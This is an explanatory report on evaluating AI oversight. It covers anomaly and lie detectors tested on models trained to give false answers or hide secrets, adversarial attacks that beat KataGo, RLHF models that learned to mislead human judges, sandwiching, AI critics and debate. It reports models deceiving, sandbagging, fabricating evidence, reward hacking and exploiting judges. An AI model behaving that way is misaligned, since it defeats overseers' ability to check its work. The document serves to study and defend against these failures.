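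The best versions averaged an AUROC of 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Using Alice's hard questions for the comparison was a good choice, because a detector that responded only to difficulty would score 0.5.

A detector could still do well by flagging any name other than "Alice", the only name in the trusted examples. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this with 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for Bob's mistakes. The trusted examples used only four of the first 16 names, all on easy questions, and the test used twelve new names of each kind on hard ones. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, detection improved on only one dataset and often got much worse.

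The results also varied by task and by model. Detectors limited to trusted data averaged at best 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, they averaged around 0.9 or higher on the arithmetic datasets, but only 0.49 on city populations and 0.53 on review sentiment, about the same as guessing. On some other datasets, Llama never learned Bob's mistakes properly, so Johnston and colleagues had nothing to detect.

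The detectors also flagged Bob-like prompts about as well when Bob's answer was correct as when it was wrong. An alarm therefore means that the model is working in an unfamiliar way, and someone still has to check whether the answer is false.

### A second goal that pulls against the supervisor

Bob's mistakes follow rules that researchers wrote. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead let training determine where the errors fell. They trained a weak model on 4,000 correctly labelled pairs of replies to identify the less harmful reply in each pair. The weak model then labelled 4,000 more pairs, and they trained a stronger model on those labels.

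The researchers added a goal that conflicts with harmlessness. In one version, training directly rewarded the strong model for leaning towards the harmful reply. In a more realistic version, the strong model also trained on 4,000 pairs labelled for helpfulness, which can favour a full answer to a dangerous request. The researchers trained a reference copy on the weak model's labels alone. If the reference copy gets a test case right and the copy trained on both goals gets it wrong, they attribute the error to the second goal. The experiment measures where these errors occur.

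To sort the test cases, Yang and colleagues trained a weak and a strong model on correct labels. They counted a case as known to a model if it gave the correct answer a confidence of at least 0.75, which divides the cases into four regions. The deception score is the share of lost cases that only the strong model knows:

$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{lost cases known to the strong model and unknown to the weak one}}{\text{all lost cases}}$$

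Here is an invented example with 4,000 test cases, of which the reference copy gets 2,800 right.

| Region | Right for the reference copy | Lost with the second goal |
|---|---|---|
| Both models know | 1,200 | 30 |
| Only the strong model knows | 700 | 60 |
| Only the weak model knows | 200 | 20 |
| Neither knows | 700 | 90 |
| Total | 2,800 | 200 |

The deception score is 60/200, or 0.30. Yang and colleagues argue that the losses should ideally occur first where neither model knows the answer, and last where only the strong model does, because the weak supervisor can't notice errors there.

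With GPT-2 and OPT models trained to score replies, the deception scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5, mostly when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Scores rose with stronger students and fell with stronger supervisors. This pattern also held when the models were trained only on which reply to prefer, without the supervisor's confidence, and for Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each experiment ran only once because of the cost.

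Adding an intermediate supervisor helped a little. When the weak model labelled data for a mid-sized model, which then labelled data for Mistral 7B, the deception score was lower and accuracy was higher than when the weak model supervised Mistral directly. But the weak model still could not notice many of the lost cases. Training only on labels that the weak model had got right with high confidence did not lower the deception score.

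### Why "deception" may be the wrong word

The score measures where errors fall, but it does not show that the strong model made them there deliberately. In the table, the cases that only the strong model knows make up 25% of the cases that could be lost, so random losses would give a score of 0.25. Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign of deception, but 0.30 would be only slightly above chance.

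They do address part of this problem. With the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, they compared the deception score with the share of all test cases that only the strong model knows. As the strong model improved, the score grew faster than that share, especially when training rewarded harmful choices directly. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

A simpler explanation is that the supervisor's labels are least informative where it is unsure. If it rates two replies as equally harmful, its label hardly influences the strong model, so a second goal can easily change the answer. This would also explain why keeping only the confident labels did not help, since the strong model then had no training cases on which the supervisor was unsure.

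One of their examples fits this reading. A user asks how to steal electricity from a utility company. The strong model trained on correct labels gave the harmless reply a confidence of 0.99, and the weak model gave it 0.43, so the case counts as known only to the strong model. But the reference copy, which learned from the weak model's labels, gave it only 0.53, and the two-goal copy gave it 0.30. So the model that got the case wrong was close to undecided before the second goal was added, and the 0.99 came from a different copy trained on correct labels.

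Yang and colleagues also looked for the effect without a second goal and found more errors in the same region. They acknowledge that they can't separate deception from ordinary wrong labels in this setting. The score is a useful warning whatever the cause, because hidden errors are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models in four ways on two sets of preference data. They measured the share of the strong model's errors in which its confidence in the right reply was below 0.25 while the weak model's was between 0.25 and 0.75. This share depended heavily on the training method. On the same dataset, it ranged from 0.2% when both models were fine-tuned to 45.7% when both were trained by reinforcement learning. On the other dataset, it was highest when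 the weak model was fine-tuned and the strong one was trained by reinforcement learning.

Osooli and colleagues suggest using variation in the strong model's confidence as a warning sign, since measuring it doesn't require a copy trained on correct labels. Across the eight settings, the share of these errors tended to rise with that variation (rank correlation 0.93). Part of that link is built into the measure, because a model whose confidence always stays near 0.5 can't be confidently wrong. Eight settings are also too few to show much more than that reinforcement learning deserves a closer look.

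### Does a planted liar know better?

The tests above assume that a model trained to give false answers still represents the true answer when it responds. Training might instead have led it to represent the false answer as true, or to give the false answer automatically, without working out the true one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that anyone testing a deception detector needs examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers don't yet have enough.

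In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked at seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the hidden belief. One family was supposed to treat the user as female and deny knowing the user's gender, but on new questions where gender mattered, its models assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

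Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, then trained 13 models from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each reasons openly about its secret in writing before it answers, then denies it in the answer. For example, a model that treats the user as female uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentence into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender when asked. The version trained from the newer Qwen model acted on its belief about gender in 78% of new questions. Another kind of model deliberately does badly at mathematics asked in English, and its reasoning mentioned this on 94% of new mathematics questions.

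The tested lie detectors had been trained on simple lies that the model was instructed to tell, such as a false statement about which country a city is in. The table shows their median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly judged honest. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Lies ordered in the prompt | Lies from training |
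|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Yes-or-no replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, detectors worked better on more capable models when the prompt had instructed the model to lie. A developer who had tested only those lies would have expected the detectors to work well on models trained to lie, but the detectors did not.

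Part of the drop comes from the cutoff, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary requests and which was in the wrong place here. The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, though its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. The kind of lie also matters, because two of the three detectors did poorly even when a prompt ordered the model to keep the same secrets about gender. The third, the "did you lie?" probe, kept its accuracy there, so its later drop probably comes from the training.

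A separate AI model that read the written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82. That score overstates its ability, because the researchers had kept only the cases in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

More recent probes have done better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested whether probes could detect eight trained models denying a hidden goal, using a separate probe for each model. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, but only 0.63 for one trained to underperform in mathematics. The paper also reports AUROCs of at least 0.98 for politically motivated falsehoods in all but the smallest model. These results support the hope that larger models carry a usable signal, but they show that probing can work on most models trained to deceive and still largely fail on one.

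### What planted falsehoods leave out

Mallen and colleagues' models answer truthfully or falsely depending on which name appears. On easy questions with Alice, the model uses its knowledge of the truth. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model could instead follow a rule that never tracks the truth but gives false answers only on questions people can't check. The human simulator in the vault example is such a model. It has no truthful setting in which to train a probe, because it produces its easy, correct answers in the same way as its false ones. A probe's success with Alice and Bob therefore doesn't show that one would work on a human simulator.

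Light fine-tuning may also leave knowledge easier to recover than longer training would. Most of the Alice and Bob models learned through a small set of added weights. When the researchers adjusted all the weights instead, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. The drop was small, but this training was still short and taught a simple rule. A model that had learned to mislead over a long period of reinforcement learning, or that gained something by hiding its knowledge, might represent the truth in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

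Most of the models are also small and old by 2026 standards, and their questions were easy for people to check. The 2026 experiments use larger models, but researchers still wrote the secrets into the training data.

Cooney and colleagues identify a circular problem that larger models won't remove. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first show what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test only on lying models whose beliefs they can already expose in some setting, which excludes any model that hides its knowledge better. Cooney and colleagues also did not train any model to evade their detectors.

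*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using Chinese models that withhold knowledge on censored subjects. Their developers did not train them to do this for an experiment, so their false answers are less artificial than Bob's. The tester still has to establish that the model knows the censored fact, and results on political subjects may be a poor guide to how a model behaves on medicine or code.

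### Building the test for a particular task

A tester can reuse the Alice and Bob design with the model they intend to deploy. They pick a mistake that their own checkers make, such as a way junior doctors often misread a scan. Then they fine-tune a copy of the model to make this mistake when a cue appears in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. The cue should take many forms, with some held out for the test, so that a method can't succeed by recognising a name.

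Before the test, the tester should ask the copy the same hard questions with and without the cue. If the answers barely differ, the copy has not learned the mistake. If the answers without the cue are often wrong, the model may not know the answers, and those questions don't belong in the test.

The tester then trains the method on easy questions without the cue and scores it on hard questions with the cue. The tester counts only the hard questions where the mistake changes the answer, because a method that had copied the mistake could still answer the others correctly.

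If the method fails on a planted mistake, that is a strong reason not to rely on it. The planted case is simpler than the real one, since the tester knows the rule behind the mistake and has confirmed that the model knows the right answers. If the method passes, the tester can make the case harder by teaching the mistake with reinforcement learning or by planting several mistakes at once.

Another version of the test takes less work because it needs no fine-tuning. The tester collects hard questions that the model answers correctly, asks them again with a note in which a user confidently states a wrong answer, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to that answer. This is close to the test that Ying and colleagues' probes failed. This version uses the deployed model itself and falsehoods that its ordinary training produced. But the note may change what the model takes to be true,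 so some of these cases may be honest mistakes.

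## Searching for hard cases that an opponent would choose

In the tests so far, the tester picks the hard cases, either from a dataset or by planting a known mistake. A deployed model may also face someone who keeps trying until it fails, like the robber who tampers with the vault's camera. A model can do well on random hard cases and still fail on one rare class of them, and an opponent who finds that class can use it every time.

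The opponent can also be a search or training process. Training against a reward model or a human judge favours answers that score better than they deserve, as the vault's planning system does when it searches for plans.

### What a clean random test shows

Suppose that a class of cases $c$ makes up a share $p(c)$ of ordinary use, and that the model fails on a share $f(c)$ of that class. Random testing estimates the average failure rate, but an opponent who can choose the class can reach the worst one:

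$$\text{average} = \sum_c p(c)\,f(c) \qquad\qquad \text{worst} = \max_c f(c)$$

If a model fails 97% of the time on a class that makes up one in 2,000 cases, that class adds less than 0.05 percentage points to the model's average failure rate.

Random tests that find no failures put an upper limit on the average failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After $n$ such tests, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%. A single failure in 3,000 raises it to about 0.16%.

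Like the PAC bounds, this limit covers only cases drawn the same way as the test cases. In the example above, a tester has a 23% chance of seeing no failures from the bad class in 3,000 random cases. An opponent who knows about the class needs only one or two attempts to cause a failure.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) measured how much more it hurts a trained player to lose chosen legal moves than random ones, using small games that included simplified versions of poker. Choosing which moves to remove was 2.2 times as effective as removing them at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in a related game with 5,531 states. Real opponents usually can't remove a player's options, so the exact ratios matter less than their growth with the size of the game.

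### A weak player that beat a superhuman one

The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is stronger than human professionals. It searches ahead before each move and plays better when it examines more positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program only to beat KataGo. This attacker played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but couldn't see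 the network's weights. It first played weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. A tester who stopped there would have concluded the patch worked.

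The researchers ran the search again. The new attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to play far better than the best humans. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games.

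The second attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% until just before the capture, when it was often too late to save the ring. A person who had played for a few months might have seen the danger sooner.

The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Its wins therefore come from a specific weakness in KataGo. Ordinary measures of strength, which rank players by the opponents they beat, would not reveal such a weakness.

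### Whether people could copy the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. According to *Human games*, the project's record of the matches, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a top human player almost certain to beat anyone. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero, a different program.

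Weaker amateurs had less success. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer of the attack, most readers couldn't carry it out because they would also need to play soundly on the rest of the board. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, one player captured a large group but still lost, and another reported beating a KataGo limited to 50 simulations per move. The attack is easy to understand and defend against, but using it against a strong program takes skill.

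### Why self-play missed it

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points. The network could count a group's liberties by having each stone pass a running total to the next, which works for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can travel around and include the same liberties again, so the group looks safer than it is. Wu estimates that large rings in danger arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training does little to push the network toward a better method. At a rate of 0.1%, 3,000 random test games would probably, but not certainly, include one.

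Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the part of this explanation that concerns the network. They trained a Go program built on a transformer, a design that lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly. An attacker that had trained further against this program won 78% of games, even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. In one position that Black should win, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. They concluded that the neighbour-to-neighbour design is not the cause and that self-play is a likely cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

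This is a failure of easy-to-hard generalization in a domain where every training game had a correct result. KataGo's rule for judging groups was right in almost every case where it was applied, and nothing in the games showed where it would fail.

### Retraining against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. The old attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then continued training the attacker, and Tseng and colleagues did the same against later versions. The table shows how often the newly trained attackers won.

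| Program attacked | KataGo examines 4,096 positions per move | KataGo searches deeper |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no practice on rings | 97% | 72% (10 million) |
| May 2023, five months of practice | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) |
| December 2023, one year of practice | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| May 2024, 1.4 years of practice | 75% | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% (65,536) |

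Each row has a different attacker, so the rise from 2023 to 2024 doesn't show that KataGo got worse. Practice made KataGo harder to attack but never made it safe. Each attacker used between 9% and 26% of the computing that went into the program it beat.

For the last row, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to withstand it. The final program beat every earlier attacker in nearly all games. Most of the successful new attacks still used rings, but with a different size, position or inner group. People find these variations no harder to defend against, but the program had not learned the general idea. Another new attack, which didn't use rings, induced the December 2023 version to give away two stones at a bad moment and won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

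These results affect how to read any claim that a new design has fixed a weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network mixing the two designs cut the old attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%, measured on 24 recorded games. Nobody in that experiment trained a new attacker against the new network, so the 24% applies only to the old attack, and a new search might find one that succeeds much more often.

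### Questions chosen because models fail on them

Developers of question sets use a simpler kind of search. For Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 set of 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields, the organisers tested each submitted question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed. The leading models scored below 10% when the set came out, and the best scored above 35% by the end of 2025.

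The starting scores were low partly because of how the questions were selected. A model will score badly on a set made up only of questions it got wrong, and some of those failures will have been bad luck. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right. It will get about 200 wrong. If the tester asks those 200 again, the model will get about 160 right without having improved. A tester should therefore ask each question several times before counting it as a weakness.

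Selecting the questions a model fails also raises the share with mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key and the model answers 90% of the others correctly. It fails 98 sound questions and is also marked wrong on the 20 with bad keys. The selected set has 118 questions, and 17% of them have wrong keys, up from 2% before selection. Someone has to check the keys again after the selection, and for hard questions this checking takes the most work.

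A test set built from one model's failures is also a weaker test of the next model, which may have different weaknesses. Higher scores on the old set can't show whether the new model has fewer weaknesses overall, so the tester has to repeat the search on the model that will be deployed.

### Who or what should search

Human searches take up experts' time, but people can explain what they find and apply it elsewhere, as Pelrine did with Leela Zero. He needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the later attacks when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, and only three to reproduce another when it searched 4,096. But people are unlikely to try strategies that look pointless. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before their program did.

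Automated search can find such strategies, but it needs a reliable way to recognise failure, which games provide. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studied a model that predicts the next chess move from the moves so far. One attacker plays only legal moves and picks the one that leads the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. A second uses a probe that reads the board from the model's activations, and picks the move that makes this reading least accurate. The rules of chess determine whether a reply is legal, so this search needs no human judge. In question answering, a program can search only among questions with known answers, or for changes to a question that shouldn't affect its answer.

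The amount of computing needed varies widely. The attacker that found the ring took about 2,200 days of computing on one graphics processor, though many processors can share the work. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing and searches for situations that expose a program's errors without training an attacker. Either kind of search may settle on one weakness, because once a trick works, there is little reward for finding another.

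A tester can also ask a second model to write hard cases. This is cheap and can produce thousands of varied questions, but the second model may share the first one's blind spots, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua worry. Go experiments offer some support for this concern. When Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from a copy of KataGo's own network, its win rate against KataGo stayed flat for 50 million training steps, although an attacker that started from random weights had learned to win 97% of games. More training might have changed that. The tester should use a second model from a different developer if possible and check its answer keys, since a model rewarded for writing questions that the tested model is marked wrong on can succeed by writing bad questions.

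The cases a search finds don't all deserve equal weight. A useful standard from Tseng and colleagues is to count a failure if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at that moment without hindsight, would consistently do much better. This standard includes the ring but excludes positions where everyone would fail.

### When the search finds nothing

Finding a failure proves that it exists, but a search may miss failures because it was too short or started in the wrong place. The $3/n$ limit doesn't help here, because a searcher's 3,000 unsuccessful attempts to find a failure are not random draws from any distribution.

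Tseng and colleagues trained three attackers against the same program, which had been through nine rounds of defence. At 4,096 positions per move, two of the attackers won only 4% and 5% of games, but the third won 59%. Testing with only the first two would have made the defence look successful. The researchers could not fully explain the difference in win rates, though the starting point and the order of training opponents may have mattered.

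Progress during a search is also a poor guide to whether it will succeed. The original ring attacker improved little for a few hundred processor-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even when the program searched deeply. A tester who stopped a day before that would have reported that the program was robust. A report on a search that finds nothing should therefore give the method, the starting point, the amount of effort and how close the search came to success, instead of a failure rate. Several searches with different starting points are more useful than one long one.

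### Keeping the cases as a test

Developers will reasonably want to train on the failures they find, but a case stops being a test once the model has trained on it. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from two of the researchers' attackers to its training data. The resulting program's success against those attackers would have revealed little, so Tseng and colleagues had to train a new attacker to find that the program was still vulnerable.

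Splitting the found cases at random between training and testing does not show whether the model can handle other kinds of weakness. Suppose a search finds 200 questions that all use the same trick. If the developer trains on 100 and tests on the other 100, the model may pass nearly all of the test questions because it has learned that trick. The tester should group cases by the kind of weakness and keep whole groups out of training, along with everything that one search method or team found. Tseng and colleagues did this by training separate attackers that played no part in the nine rounds. At 512 positions per move, these attackers won 81% and 91% of games against the final program.

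A test set becomes less reliable if developers consult it often, even if they never train on it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that using a test to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings puts some pressure on the model to pass that test. The tester should keep the cases private, limit how often anyone scores a model on them, and run a new search after each round of retraining, with at least as much effort as went into the search that found the last failure.

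## Finding out whether people can recognise wrong answers

The tests so far measure the model against correct answers from someone more reliable than the people who label the easy cases. Developers can also use those correct answers to measure how many wrong ones people accept. They need to know this if they train on human approval or rely on users to catch mistakes after release.

### Giving judges answers whose correctness is known

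The tester collects a model's answers to questions with ground truth and asks judges who don't know the correct answers to mark each one right or wrong. The judges should have the same time, training and tools as the people who will do the real checking, because a specialist with plenty of time will catch errors that a hurried rater misses. The tester then calculates the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judges marked right.

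The harm from accepting wrong answers at a given rate depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose judges accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the judges accept 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so about 8% of the answers they accept are wrong. If it gets only 50 of 100 harder questions right, they accept 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 25% are wrong. The judges' acceptance rates are the same in both cases, but their approval is much weaker evidence that an answer is right on the harder questions.

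The wrong answers should come from the model that the judges will supervise. If training rewarded that model for being believed, its errors may be harder to spot than ones a tester invents.

### What training on approval did to the judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a model on people's approval. The team had people judge answers from two models with 7 billion parameters, one for reading comprehension and one for programming, before and after RLHF.

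For the reading task, 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which was too little time to read it properly. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and the judge decided which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed a much longer set of tests, 34 on average. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

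The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, a task-specific one that imitated people's verdicts on arguments like these and a general one that learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' replies. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled how the judges checked programs.

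| Training | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. After the task-specific training, the judges did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

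The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The error rate rose for 71% of the judges in the first reading comparison, 76% in the second and 90% in programming, so the result wasn't due to just a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues read the judges' explanations to find out what had changed. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained one made up more convincing evidence, such as economic statistics presented as quotations. It also stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so judges gave up following the logic and relied on tests. Its wrong programs often passed every test a judge wrote, although the model was never shown those tests. In one case,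 the trained model's program passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the false-acceptance rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the damage.

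A method that passes a test on planted errors may still miss errors that ordinary training produces. Wen and colleagues tried a kind of probe that had reached an AUROC of 99.3% at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the models trained for approval, it did little better than guessing.

These models are small and old, and judges with more time would probably have caught more errors. The size of the effect may be quite different for a current model and a careful team. A developer can measure it by running the same comparison before and after their own training.

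### Why training keeps the errors that a check misses

Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions and gets 60 right. The judge accepts all 60 right answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, and rejects the other 30. Training then rewards acceptance until the judge accepts everything. The model has to change its 30 rejected answers, which it can do by learning either the right answers or more convincing wrong ones.

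| | Before training | After learning right answers | After learning convincing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Wrong and rejected | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and accepted | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Total accepted | 70 | 100 | 100 |

The judge's approval rises from 70% to 100% in both cases, so approval alone can't show which one happened. The 10 errors that the judge missed at the start remain in both, because the model was already earning full reward for them. On questions where the model doesn't know the right answer, it may only be able to increase its reward by giving a more convincing wrong one.

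In the example, the false-acceptance rate rises from 25% to 100% in both columns, even though the model that learned right answers got no better at fooling the judge. It only corrected the errors that were easy to spot, so the comparison is misleading. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the example, that leaves 10 questions for the model that learned right answers, and the judge accepted all 10 wrong answers both times. It leaves 40 for the model that learned convincing wrong answers, and the rate on those still rises from 25% to 100%.

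### Sandwiching

Judges may do better with help from AI, but testing whether the help works still requires someone who knows the right answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment for this, now called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Samuel Bowman and colleagues developed it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

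The model in the middle is capable of doing the task well but does not yet do it as well as experts. The non-experts want the right result but can't do the task or check the model's work without help. They try to get good work from the model using an oversight technique, such as questioning it. The experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result. If the non-experts do about as well as experts would have, the technique has made up for their missing knowledge. Researchers can revise the technique and run the experiment again. For example, people without medical training might supervise a model's diagnoses, with doctors grading the outcome.

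In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The improvement may simply have come from many participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

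That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never really checks the model's answers. Suppose the model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and the person knows 20 of the answers, including 10 that the model gets wrong. Together they score 85, but the person has accepted all 15 of the model's errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

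Recchia and colleagues then chose questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They told 192 people that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on exactly three of the four questions each person saw. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have got by always agreeing with it.

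Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This had no clear effect on overall accuracy, but it helped on questions the model got wrong, where people moved less readily towards its answer. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Tests of an oversight technique should therefore compare it with simply trusting the model and report accuracy separately for cases where the model is wrong.

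### AI critics

A judge who can't find an error may still recognise it when someone points it out. An AI critic can help by listing what is wrong with an answer.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested critics during training. They used a weaker AI model to judge mathematics solutions, imitating a future in which supervisors are less capable than the system they supervise. One copy of the stronger model wrote a solution and another argued that it was wrong. The judge gave eight verdicts. If six of them accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

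Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on correct answers, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between the two. The gain is only two points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That matters more in practice, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

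The critic can also fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until the judge sided with it on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic improved the judge's verdicts on code and logic problems in only three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less checking of its own when it had a critic.

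A tester can measure both conditions in advance by giving the critic and the judge the same set of right and wrong answers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a similar test with 145 planted errors. Two AI reviewers, both older models, found only a small fraction, but a one-sentence instruction to verify the work roughly doubled the number they found. This suggests that testers should try several prompts before concluding that a critic can't help.

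### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. The debaters take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which gave more true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

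The largest recent test with people partly supports this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

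The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. In another group, each judge questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. That group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise is evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but judges who are wrong 42% of the time are not a reliable check. The final 9-point gap between the groups is also uncertain, because each percentage seems to come from only 80 or 90 judges and chance could easily produce a difference that large. The group that read debates also had more room to improve.

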